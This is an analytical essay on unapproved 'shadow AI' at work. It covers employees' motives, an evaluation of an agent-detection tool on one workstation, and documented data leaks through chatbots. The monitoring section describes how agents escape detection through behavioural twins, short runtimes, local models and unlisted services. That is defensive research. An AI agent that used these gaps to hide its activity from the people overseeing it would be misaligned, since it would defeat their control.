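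Some people use unapproved AI because it makes a large difference to whether they can keep up at work. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and low-vision software professionals who secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it. One described the choice as using it behind the scenes and keeping the job, or being slower than everyone else. Three used it on their personal laptops. The workers' fear about their jobs was that they would fall behind without AI, not that it would replace them.

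Easy access is the simplest explanation and perhaps the strongest. Among the employees in the Melbourne study who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer (some used both). When the analyst needs a summary by four o'clock, she can open a public chatbot in seconds. A request to IT might take weeks, and by then she is used to the chatbot. When 1Password asked 1,709 employees why they had downloaded apps of any kind without checking with IT, their answers were mostly about convenience and productivity, and only 4% said they hadn't known they needed to ask.

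### How people excuse it

If so few people are unaware of the rules, most who break them must have some way of feeling comfortable about it. Criminologists call this neutralisation. The person broadly accepts a rule but finds a reason why it doesn't apply this time.

Employees seem to find it easy to justify unapproved AI use. In a survey reported in Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, and 60% would accept security risks to work more efficiently or meet a deadline. In PagerDuty's survey, 72% believed they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team responsible for managing it, and 81% thought their leaders followed different rules. An employee who believes both can feel justified in breaking a rule that seems mistaken and that leaders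 seem to ignore.

As with other motives that people report in surveys, though, the excuse may have come after the habit.

Some employees who say their employer tolerates unapproved AI use are right. In the digitalisation survey, 21% expected their employer to overlook it as long as they finished their work on time. Many managers even support it. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of employees who used unapproved AI said their direct manager knew and supported it. If 59% of employees use unapproved AI and 43% of those lack their manager's support, only about 25% of all employees use it without that support. A supervisor in the study of blind and low-vision professionals had "turned a blind eye" to AI use several times and expected to keep doing so when people used it responsibly.

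For most of the Cybernews users, then, the manager knows about the unapproved AI use, but the company's security team may have no record of it. Since these employees aren't hiding it from the person most likely to judge their work, fear of replacement is an unlikely reason for their choice of tool.

### Use by executives

The available figures suggest that unapproved AI use is more common among people with more power and job security. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 59% of employees overall. If employees used these tools mainly because they feared replacement, one would expect the opposite.

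That 93% comes from a subgroup of a survey of 1,003 people, so the true figure could be much lower. The Melbourne study provides more reliable evidence of the same pattern, but by income rather than rank. High earners were more likely than others to use AI in ways that broke policy, even after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI. The difference was small, and income explained only about 3% of the variation.

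High earners, the group that broke the rules most, were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Among them, 54% agreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, compared with 26% of middle earners and 17% of low earners. This counts against the claim that fear drives unapproved use, but it isn't conclusive, because someone can be optimistic about the labour market and still worry about their own job.

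Seniority could matter for reasons unrelated to fear. Executives have long documents to read and little time, and few people are in a position to stop them. Some may assume that their own approval is enough. They may also be confident in their judgement. TechRadar reports that in PagerDuty's survey, senior leaders were more likely than lower-level managers to think they understood AI for their job better than the team managing it. Alternatively, executives may use unapproved AI about as much as everyone else but feel safer admitting it.

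Two other frequently cited figures concern attitudes rather than use. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that 69% of presidents and top executives surveyed by the security company BlackFog were comfortable with staff using unsanctioned AI. It also reports that Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, found that 69% of executives put speed before security, compared with 37% of staff. Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, who are poorly placed to report the views of frontline staff. Digitalisation World attributes the same 69% to the survey it describes, so Teramind may well have reused BlackFog's result, and it would be a mistake to count the two as separate evidence.

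### What people hide, and how much of it is fear

Fear is more likely to explain why people conceal AI use than why they use it. Concealment is less common than the Melbourne study's 61% suggests, since that figure includes 19% who had only rarely avoided revealing their use. Atlassian found that roughly three in four US knowledge workers were open about their AI use with their manager and peers. Braun (2025), in *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses*, reports that nearly a third of workers kept it secret from their employer. These figures are fairly consistent, and suggest that about a quarter to a third of employees habitually keep their AI use secret and many more have done so occasionally.

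The most direct evidence that fear leads employees to hide their AI use is a 2024 survey by Slack, the workplace messaging company. According to Fortune (2024), 44% of the employees who used AI secretly were afraid it would take their job. Without a figure for employees who were open about using AI, this is weak evidence of why people hid it. In the Melbourne study, about two in five employees believed AI would replace jobs in their area. The wording and samples differ, but secretive users don't seem much more fearful than employees in general. Nearly as many of the secretive users in Slack's survey (43%) said their company didn't encourage AI, and Slack's head of research attributed the secrecy mainly to unclear norms.

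BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports that 30% of workers hid their AI use because they feared losing their jobs. This figure doesn't separate fear of being replaced by AI from fear of being fired for breaking a rule. The second fear has a basis, since 48% of the people in PagerDuty's survey whose employer had caught them breaking AI policy had faced formal discipline. When the AI users in that survey explained why they would keep quiet about it, about 30% mentioned restrictive policies or their coworkers' reactions and 29% mentioned uncertainty about the rules.

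Other people hide their AI use because they benefit from secrecy. The main reason Braun gives is that employees think AI gives them a "secret advantage" over their peers. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) found, by contrast, that workers hid AI use from managers and evaluators but were open about it with colleagues, which suggests that they wanted an advantage over the employer or the client instead. One worker used the time saved to take a long weekend, and consultants on fixed-price contracts shared their methods with each other but didn't tell clients how little time the work had taken.

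An employee who reveals that a report now takes ten minutes may expect to be given nine more, much as Roy's machinists expected a cut in the piece rate. This worry about pay and workload can exist alongside fear of replacement, and a manager would see the same silence whichever was the cause.

On balance, employees use unapproved AI mostly because it is convenient, their employers' tools are poor and managers tolerate it. Fear of being replaced probably leads some to hide their use, perhaps a minority of those who do, though no survey cited here measures that share properly. Fear for their jobs was also a minority motive among the self-described saboteurs in Writer's survey.

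### Data that would separate the motives

An inexpensive first step would be a better survey, which could ask each person which tool they last used for work, whether they believed it was allowed, who knew about it and whether they expected AI to replace them. Researchers could then compare employees in the same kind of job who do and don't fear replacement. If that fear leads people to hide their AI use, those who have it should hide more, especially on the tasks that justify their salary. People who only want convenience would probably use unapproved tools wherever the approved ones are weak, and would have little reason to hide this from a manager who doesn't mind.

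An experiment could separate the motives more reliably. Suppose 40% of a firm's employees use a personal chatbot for work, and the firm gives everyone an approved one that is just as good. In a random half of its teams, managers can see individual usage logs. In the other half, only security staff can. Employees know who can see their logs. If unapproved use fell to 10% where only security staff could see the logs and 25% where managers could, the approved chatbot would have reduced unapproved use by 30 percentage points in the first group. The prospect of a manager reading the logs would account for the 15-point difference between the groups.

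Those 15 points could still reflect concerns about reputation, workload or replacement. To measure the effect of fear of replacement, the firm could promise some of the teams with visible logs that nobody would lose their job because of what was in the logs. If unapproved use in those teams then fell from 25% to 20%, fear of replacement would account for at least 5 of the 15 points, or more if some employees didn't believe the promise. A similar promise not to raise anyone's workload would test whether people were trying to keep the time they had saved.

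A firm couldn't rely on employees' own answers to measure unapproved AI use, because people with something to hide would be the least likely to answer accurately. It would need technical records, but an employee could avoid those by photographing her screen and using the chatbot on her phone.

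## What monitoring tools detect and what they miss

When the analyst pastes a client's spreadsheet into her own chatbot on the company laptop, the firm could record something about her prompt at several points. Software in the browser can capture the text. Other software can list the programs on the laptop, and network equipment can log where the data went. The chatbot's provider stores the whole conversation but gives the firm records only of company accounts. The table lists these points in the same order.

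| Layer | Input | Rule | Output | Main uses it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser controls | Text and files submitted to a website | Does a policy cover this site? | Audit entry or block | Unlisted sites, desktop programs, personal devices |
| Data-loss prevention | Content on its way out of the firm | Does it look like sensitive data? | Warning, block or alert | Sensitive content the rule doesn't recognise, personal devices |
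| Software inventory | Records of installed programs | Does a program match a known product? | List of products on each device | Chatbots in a browser, home-made scripts, whether anyone uses a product |
| Endpoint detection (on laptops and other devices) | Running programs and their connections | Do they match a known product or a suspicious pattern? | Alert naming the device and user | Unlisted tools, agents that run in the cloud, personal devices |
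| Network logs | Connections that leave the company network | Record each one | Destination, time, sometimes user and volume | Content, models run locally, laptops used elsewhere |
| Cloud-access controls | Network logs | Does the destination match a catalogue of services? | Report on apps and users | Services outside the catalogue, AI features inside approved software |
| Provider's enterprise logs | Activity in the company's account | Record it | Prompts, answers and uploaded files | Personal accounts, other providers |

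### From the browser to the provider

Microsoft openly documents the limits of its monitoring products. Employers can use the workplace version of its Edge browser to audit or block the text and files that employees submit to consumer AI apps from managed laptops. The controls work only on apps that an administrator selects from a list of 21. Some apps intermittently send encoded content to changing addresses, which can interfere with the controls. To cover Chrome on Windows, the employer also has to install Microsoft's browser extension.

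Data-loss prevention focuses on content. Microsoft says its version combines content inspection with contextual analysis and can identify financial records, health information or intellectual property. It would probably flag a spreadsheet full of account numbers but might miss two sentences about a client's plan to sell a division, even though those sentences could do more damage.

Monitoring tools can produce more alerts than staff have time to check. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that data-loss prevention had flagged more than 1,300 events in a month. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 108 hours. The total doesn't show whether ten employees were responsible or 1,000.

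The analyst's chatbot runs in her browser, so a software inventory would list only the browser. Her prompt is encrypted once it leaves the laptop, so an ordinary network log records the destination but not the text. Microsoft's cloud-discovery service can read 35 log formats from firewalls and similar equipment, but 12 of them lack the user's name, the number of bytes uploaded, or both. From such a log, the firm might learn that somebody visited a chatbot, but not who it was or whether they asked a question or uploaded a client's accounts.

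Cloud-access controls make these logs easier to interpret. Microsoft's service compares them with a catalogue of more than 31,000 cloud apps and reports which ones people used. According to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*, the service can't discover an app that isn't in the catalogue by default. It also gives each app a risk score based on more than 90 factors, such as security certifications and the age of the web domain. The score describes the provider, so it would be the same whether the analyst had asked the app for a synonym or uploaded the spreadsheet to it.

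A personal account on an approved service is particularly easy to miss. If the firm pays for the enterprise version of the analyst's chatbot, a log of destinations and data volumes may look the same whether she used her work account or her personal one. Browser controls can reveal more than such a log. Microsoft's, for example, distinguish apps that an employee opens with a work account from those she opens without one.

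AI features inside approved software raise a similar problem, because the data goes to a vendor the firm already uses and the traffic may look ordinary. Managers in the Australian study said product updates mentioned AI only in the small print, and that vendors changed the underlying model whenever they liked. An employer could have a complete record of who opened a program without knowing that the program had started sending documents to a language model.

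The provider's enterprise logs contain the most detail. McDowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* describes a connector that brings ChatGPT Enterprise conversations into Microsoft's compliance software, but that record would contain no conversations from the analyst.

Each layer is also best suited to measuring a different kind of coverage. Network logs come closest to counting the people who use AI, at least on the company network. Data-loss prevention is better for counting sensitive tasks, and enterprise logs are best for counting tasks of every kind, but only on the approved tool. An employer can't add the three counts together, because one upload may appear in all of them.

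An empty log is hard to interpret. Only one of the 27 Australian organisations reported no unapproved AI use, which it attributed to early blocking. That may be right, but its records would look much the same if staff had moved to their phones. Employees at another organisation built their own AI document search systems, and management found out only when the employees wanted to share them. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose to interview people because they thought logs, surveys and incident data alone could not give a meaningful picture of unapproved use.

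### Why agents are harder to find than chatbots

Most chatbots have a well-known web address, and people usually open them in a browser, but an agent can be almost any program. Canale and Soulis point out that a working agent fits into a few dozen lines of code, needs no installer or product name, and may run for only a few seconds. It may contact a model directly, through a cloud platform, or through an aggregator (a company that resells access to many models). If it uses a model on the same laptop, no prompt crosses the network.

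A network log doesn't show which program opened a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script on the same laptop look alike if both contact the same AI provider. Software on the laptop can tell them apart, but it then has to identify which programs are agents, and an agent edits files, installs packages and runs tests much as a developer does. Security products usually look for malicious behaviour, but an agent normally does what its user asked. The employer wants to know whether the agent was authorised, and its behaviour doesn't show that.

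Encrypted traffic contains more information than ordinary logs record. Canale and Soulis cite research in which an eavesdropper used the sizes of encrypted packets to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. Other researchers identified which model produced the traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy. An employer could in principle use such methods to find agents, but it would need equipment on the network path and trained classifiers. The result would be a probability that didn't identify the program or user, and the method comes close to reading the content.

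Security vendors have begun to look for agents on devices. The preview version of Microsoft Defender's agent discovery supports 23 products, including coding agents, desktop apps and extensions for code editors. It counts each combination of user, device and product as one agent, so someone who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop appears once. It also records details such as each agent's connected services and whether it can act without asking for approval. These details are far more useful than a web address, but Defender collects them only for supported products.

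### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

To find agents that aren't on such a list, one has to know what else they leave behind. Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on a Windows computer into six layers:

- **Identity:** the program's name, location and publisher.
- **Runtime:** what the program is doing now, including the other programs it has started.
- **Network:** its connections and the services at the other end.
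- **Installation:** records that someone installed it.
- **Configuration:** its settings and saved state.
- **History:** traces of earlier use.

They then sort agents into nine classes and judge which layers usually provide the main evidence for each. One class is supporting software such as MCP servers, which are small programs that give an agent access to tools or data.

| Class | Example | Layers with the main evidence |
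|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except runtime |
| AI-native code editors | Cursor | All except runtime |
| Assistants inside code editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six |
| Browsers with agents and AI extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
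| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A short script that calls a model | Runtime, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap, since a coding agent may run inside a code editor and start several MCP servers. The mapping comes from building a detector, so it doesn't show how often a search would succeed, but it explains why employers need more than one kind of monitoring. For example, a popular program for running models locally leaves evidence in every layer on the laptop, but a firm that watches only outside traffic would miss its prompts.

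Home-made agents are the hardest kind for an inventory to detect. When Canale and Soulis compared two agents on the same computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python script that behaved the same way left evidence in two, through its connection to a model provider and the commands it was running. For the script, an inventory would have listed only Python, which many people have for other reasons.

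### Two programs that behave alike

If home-made agents have no product name, an employer might try to recognise them by their behaviour. For example, it could flag any script that has a secure connection to an outside service and has also started a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Canale and Soulis argue that this rule can't work on its own, because every agent has a possible "behavioural twin".

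Suppose a Python script contacts Anthropic's model service every five seconds and passes a command to a shell each time. A second copy does the same but contacts PyPI, a public index of Python software. The first behaves like an agent and the second is ordinary automation, but on the laptop they have the same processes, timing and number of connections.

In the notation that Canale and Soulis use, each program *p* has an observable footprint

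x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β is its behaviour and ι is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs *a* and *b* are twins if

β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b)

A detector that uses only β must give the harmless program and the agent the same answer, so it either flags the program or misses the agent.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial. How much it matters depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being twins, and a developer's computer has plenty of them. Suppose that 50 of a firm's 1,000 laptops run an agent and 300 others run ordinary tools with the same pattern. A rule that flagged every laptop with that pattern would raise 350 alerts, 86% of them false.

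Better behavioural detectors may still be possible. A model's answer usually arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command just after the stream ends. These patterns could distinguish many real agents from ordinary automation. Canale and Soulis tested only simpler rules based on whether a program had a connection and a shell.

### The test of Agent Detector

Agent Detector uses both a program's identity and its behaviour to detect AI use. It checks a Windows computer every hour against a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. One of its rules flags a program as a probable agent if the program contacts a model and has started a shell, directly or through another program. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, and it notifies users instead of blocking them.

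Canale and Soulis tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. The agents ran harmless commands and contacted real services with invalid keys, so no model answered them. The components were AI software that isn't an agent on its own, such as an MCP server. The benign workloads included three behavioural twins and ordinary development tasks such as downloading packages.

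They ran the whole set five times with ordinary user rights and five times as an administrator. In each trial, they waited 8 seconds, then observed the program for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that time, while the simpler detectors checked about once a second. The table gives the results with ordinary user rights, counting a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs.

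| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Components found (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script with a connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software package installation. On the same workstation, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop program. Neither rule detected the agent that used a local model or the one that controlled a browser without a shell.

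Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how reliably it finds agents. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and when run with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis also ran three agents outside the main set to test known limits: one used an intermediary service missing from the catalogue, one had finished before the scan, and one ran in a virtual machine. Agent Detector missed all three. Including them would lower the main result to 12 of 15, or 80%.

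They had also corrected the program after seeing earlier results. One version flagged a benign workload, and the next missed all four agents whose providers share network addresses with unrelated websites. The final version handled all five correctly, but those cases are no longer a fair test of how it would perform on new ones.

### How timing affects detection

Most of the synthetic agents kept their connection and shell open throughout the test, which made them easy to find. To test a harder case, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. Agent Detector detected it in 15 scans, or 38% (95% confidence interval: 23% to 54%). It detected both the model connection and a shell, the combination that identifies a probable agent, in only 4 scans.

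Even if each scan had only a 38% chance of detecting a running agent, repeated scans could reveal that someone has one. If the agent ran for eight hours and the hourly scans were independent, the chance that at least one would find it is about 98%. If it ran for only ten minutes a day, hourly scans at random moments would find it on about 6% of days, and the chance of finding it at least once in 20 working days would be about 73%. Either way, the firm would learn much more about whether the agent existed than about how much work it did.

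Scanning every five minutes would catch the ten-minute agent on roughly 61% of days, on the same assumptions. It would take little computing time, since one scan took about 0.15 seconds. Continuous logging could also catch very brief agents, but it produces a lot of data, and Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

A connection contains a numerical address, which many unrelated websites may share, so Agent Detector often can't match the address to an AI service unless Windows still has a record of the name it looked up. In another experiment, Canale and Soulis had four agents keep their connections open for six minutes, and repeated this three times. Agent Detector identified the service in 168 of 288 scans, but never after 295 seconds. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its service, so Agent Detector can identify connections to it without that record.

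### What a test on one computer can establish

A single twin that fools a behavioural detector is enough to show that the detector's rule can fail, and Canale and Soulis had three. But such a small test can't show how often a detector would fail across a company. The nine benign workloads weren't a random sample of ordinary programs, and even if they had been, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 34%.

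Real agents may also differ from synthetic ones in how often they contact a model or start a shell. Canale and Soulis did check for nine real AI tools on the workstation, and Agent Detector gave the expected status for all of them. However, the detection tools and the inventory used to check their results relied on similar information. When run as an administrator, Agent Detector reported two AI services as active, although they run whether or not anyone uses the associated apps. An employer that treated "active" as "in use" would overestimate how much its staff used AI.

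Canale and Soulis propose a field study in which the detector would run silently on a group of employees' computers for a few weeks, after staff had been informed and consulted. The study could estimate the number of false alarms and the share of agents that have no product name. To find out how many agents the detector missed, researchers would also need a separate record of the agents that ran, such as a complete list kept by volunteers.

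### Vendor estimates of what employers can see

Without such a study, people often rely on estimates from monitoring vendors. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) says most security programmes detect only about a third of their organisation's AI footprint. Snyk sells security software, and its press release promotes a platform for closing this gap.

Snyk didn't measure what security teams could see. It scanned about 1.39 million code repositories, the folders where developers keep a project's files, from 3,044 customer accounts. According to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026), Snyk found an average of 0.080 AI models per repository and 0.241 AI components of all kinds, including models, agent frameworks, datasets and tools:

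0.080 / 0.241 = 33%

The "third" is the number of models divided by the number of AI components. It measures visibility only if security teams have a complete list of their models and know about no other components. It also leaves out employees' use of chatbots, so it would not change if an analyst pasted more spreadsheets into one.

Snyk's two editions are poor evidence for the press release headline's further claim that the blind spot is "growing fast", because the sample grew from just over 500 accounts to more than 3,000 between them. The first edition, *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), reported nearly the same ratio, with 0.24 models and 0.68 components per repository. Components per repository fell by about two-thirds between the editions, probably because of the change in the sample. The share of accounts with agent software rose from 28.4% to 33%, which the new sample could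 also partly explain.

Snyk has better evidence that agents are common on developers' computers. It examined nearly 10,000 developer environments, and Canale and Soulis report that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server. But the sample included early adopters, and developers are much more likely than most office workers to use this kind of software. The result also doesn't show how many of the servers were unapproved.

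Employers probably miss a lot of AI use, given how many blind spots the separate monitoring layers have, but neither Snyk's estimate nor the workstation test gives a defensible figure for the share they miss. An individual firm could get a rough figure by asking a random sample of employees to keep a confidential diary of their AI use for a week, then comparing the diaries with its logs. Employees might leave out use they want to hide, so the result would be an upper limit on the share of AI use its logs capture, provided that the diaries and logs were otherwise accurate.

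### Withheld knowledge and deliberately poor work

Better software could fill some of these gaps, but no software log can show what the analyst knows and chose not to write down, such as the three warning signs she left out of her pricing instructions for the firm's agent.

The twin argument applies to people here. A colleague who never learned the three warning signs could submit exactly the same instructions after the same number of edits. Any rule based only on the log must treat the two women alike, although only one is withholding knowledge.

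Deliberately poor work is just as ambiguous. Suppose an employee gives the approved assistant a vague prompt, gets a weak summary and forwards it unchanged. The provider's enterprise log could contain every word, but the record would fit sabotage, haste or lack of training equally well. Even a run of bad summaries might only mean that nobody had shown the employee how to use the assistant.

The firm would learn more by checking the work, for example by running the agent on old contracts that the analyst had priced herself. If the agent consistently priced the risky ones too low, the firm would have good evidence that the instructions were missing something, but it would still have to find out whether she had left it out on purpose.

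## Data leaks through chatbots and other AI tools

The analyst did not tell the firm about her three warning signs, but she gave a client's figures to an outside company to finish by four o'clock. Nobody at the firm knows that the figures have left. The figures could now spread in several ways, and an AI tool can also leak data she never typed into it.

| Route | How it could happen to the analyst | What the firm could still do |
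|---|---|---|
| Submission | She pastes the spreadsheet into her own chatbot | Ask her to delete the chat |
| Retention or exposure by the provider | The provider keeps the chat, and a software fault or a break-in reveals it | Ask the provider who had access |
| A shared conversation | She creates a link to the chat, and somebody posts it where a search engine finds it | Have her withdraw the link and hope that nobody kept a copy |
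| Abused access | She connects an AI tool to her work email, and an attacker steals the tool's access key | Cancel the key, if the firm knows it exists |

A leaked chat can reveal only what an employee put into it and what the chatbot answered, but an attacker who abuses an AI tool's access gets whatever the tool could open, perhaps including ten years of email that the employee never meant to show to an AI. The risk is greater with agents, since they usually have all their user's access rights. Canale and Soulis cite security researchers who warn that personal agents can become hidden channels for data and bypass traditional data-loss prevention.

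### When a submission counts as a breach

If a firm forbids staff to put client data into outside chatbots, an analyst breaks that policy as soon as she pastes in a client's spreadsheet, whether or not anyone ever reads it.

She may also have caused a legal data breach, depending on the law and the data. Privacy laws protect information about people, so sharing a client company's sales figures might break a confidentiality agreement without concerning a privacy regulator. In the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW), public agencies have special duties when a breach is likely to cause serious harm to someone affected, as the NSW Reconstruction Authority explains in its register of such breaches. These duties include informing the state's Privacy Commissioner, according to IPC NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025).

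Removing names doesn't necessarily take data outside these laws. Under the law in neighbouring Victoria, information is personal if someone could reasonably work out who it is about. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) warns that even without names, the details may identify a person when combined with other sources.

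Proof that an outsider saw the data is a much higher standard. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure to an unauthorised party is confirmed, not just potential exposure. But with a chatbot, the unauthorised party could be the provider. The Victorian regulator takes this view, and treats personal information as disclosed to OpenAI once an employee enters it into ChatGPT, even if nobody at OpenAI opens the chat. To prove that a person read it, an employer would need further evidence, such as an access log or a copy found online.

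### Source code at Samsung and a court report in Victoria

Canale and Soulis briefly describe an early example of such a leak at Samsung, which learned in 2023 that staff had entered confidential source code into a public chatbot. The company responded by banning them from using generative AI. The uploads put Samsung's own secrets at risk rather than the public's personal information. Canale and Soulis do not say why staff uploaded the code, and they give no evidence that a competitor obtained it.

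The Victorian case is much better documented, because the regulator investigated it for months. A child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The worker's employer, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, had not approved ChatGPT or clearly forbidden it. The department had general policies on technology and privacy but no rules about generative AI, and it did not block ChatGPT.

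The worker's manager reviewed and signed off the report. About a week later, on the day of a hearing, a lawyer for the department read it and noticed strange language and a weak assessment of the risks. One passage described the father using a doll for sexual purposes. A later passage listed the same doll as a strength of the parents' care, because they had given the child "age-appropriate toys". The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors didn't change the outcome for the child.

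The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor the regulator could check this, because the department's browsing logs recorded visits to the ChatGPT website but not what anyone typed there. The worker also resigned, which limited the department's chance to ask questions.

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner nonetheless concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other personal details. Names appeared often in the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and colleagues recalled the worker demonstrating the tool with clients' names. The worker also wanted to save time, and removing and then restoring every name would have been slow. A worker careful enough to do that would probably also have noticed the passage about the doll. This reasoning is persuasive, but checking the worker's chat history could have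 settled the question in minutes.

The department reported the incident in December 2023. In September 2024 the regulator found that it had seriously breached two privacy principles by failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The department had broken the law, although it had no rule on AI that the worker could have violated. The regulator ordered it to stop child protection staff from using such tools, and to block 15 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly, until November 2026.

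It is hard to tell how far the problem went beyond one report. The department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Neither number measures leaks, since people also write stilted prose themselves and a visit to a website can be harmless. But this uncertainty didn't justify the department's response that the investigation hadn't found any staff using generative AI to write content for sensitive work, because the regulator had found that in the court report.

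The worker said they used ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs, and did not cite fear of replacement as a reason.

### A contractor's spreadsheet in New South Wales

Monitoring detected a leak at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, which helps communities rebuild after disasters, but the authority needed months to find out what data had leaked. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports on a parliamentary hearing where officials explained what happened. In March 2025 a contractor downloaded a large file from one of the authority's Salesforce systems and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, which broke the state government's IT policies.

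According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the file was a spreadsheet of 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows about people in a housing programme for flood victims. It included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health information, but no passport, tax or driver's licence numbers. Forensic analysts eventually found that the breach affected 2,031 people, so counting each row as a person would have overstated the number affected about sixfold.

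The authority's internal IT monitoring detected the file, but the full record of the upload was in the contractor's own account. The contractor provided the correct files only after the authority had asked several times. The upload took place between 12 and 15 March. The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, formally learned of it on 7 July, about 16 weeks later, and the people affected didn't find out until October. Saffin told the hearing that it had taken that long to identify the files involved, and that this wasn't satisfactory.

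The authority says there is no evidence that anyone has published the data or that a third party has seen it, and it considers the risk of misuse low. But it also listed the case in its register of breaches likely to cause serious harm, and entered "ongoing" for how long the information was available. These statements are a little hard to reconcile, though the authority may have preferred to notify people when it couldn't rule out harm. Searches of the internet and the dark web can find published data, but they can't detect whether someone read it without publishing it.

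An independent review called for clearer policies and more regular checks of data security. The authority has since limited manual downloads from its core systems and introduced controls to stop staff uploading personal information to AI tools. The download limits may be more useful, since they also make it harder to move a spreadsheet to a personal device and upload it from there.

The authority hasn't publicly explained why the contractor uploaded the file. The wrong files could have been an honest mistake or an attempt to hide something, perhaps only out of fear of punishment. The Victorian worker's motive, convenience, is the only one known in these cases.

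This is weak evidence against the claim that fear of replacement drives unapproved use. Investigators wanted to know which data had leaked, so they had little reason to ask whether anyone expected to lose their job to AI. Investigations also miss people who successfully hide their AI use.

### Stolen access to connected accounts

Data can also escape without an employee submitting anything to a chatbot. Security Point Break (2026) describes how attackers broke into Drift, a platform run by the software company Salesloft, and abused its connection to Salesforce to steal access tokens. An access token is a digital key that lets one service into another without a password. The security company Zscaler said it suffered a data breach as a result, although the attackers hadn't directly compromised its infrastructure.

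Zscaler's breach came through a supplier's connection, so it isn't evidence about shadow AI or employees' motives. But an attacker could use the same method against an AI assistant that an employee had linked to her work account. If she had linked it without approval, the firm might not know there was a key to revoke. Deleting her chats wouldn't shut the attacker out, because a stolen key works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

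In IBM's (2026) study of breached organisations, just over 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) caused 27% of these breaches, so attackers got in this way at between 5% and 6% of all the organisations studied. This figure covers both approved and unapproved tools, and attackers have no particular reason to prefer either.

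Approving a tool doesn't prevent data exposure. Meta, for example, left 45,000 data tables open to its own employees. But with an approved tool, the security team at least has a supplier to call and a list of the accounts involved.

### How often employees send sensitive data to AI tools

Large collections of security data contain far more submissions of data to AI tools than confirmed leaks. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, but its main findings on shadow AI come from a separate set of alerts from data-loss prevention software. In those alerts, shadow AI was the third most common action by insiders without malicious intent, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. The alerts record policy violations, and Verizon doesn't claim that an outsider saw the data in each case.

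Employees submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other type of data, as at Samsung. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the violations. If that is a share of the 858,440 AI-related alerts that Verizon analysed, it comes to about 27,000. Any of these could involve valuable intellectual property or a manual that the company has already put online.

Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), calls this a tripling of unapproved use. But in the report's summary, the figure covers AI use that was "authorized or not", so it includes people who use the company assistant as intended.

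A better estimate of unapproved use combines it with another of Verizon's figures, that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts:

0.45 × 67% = 30%

If regular users are as likely as other users to have a non-corporate account, about 30% of employees would be regular users with such an account. This is close to the lower end of what the surveys suggest for an ordinary month, even though Verizon's data excludes personal phones. Some of these employees may not have been breaking a rule.

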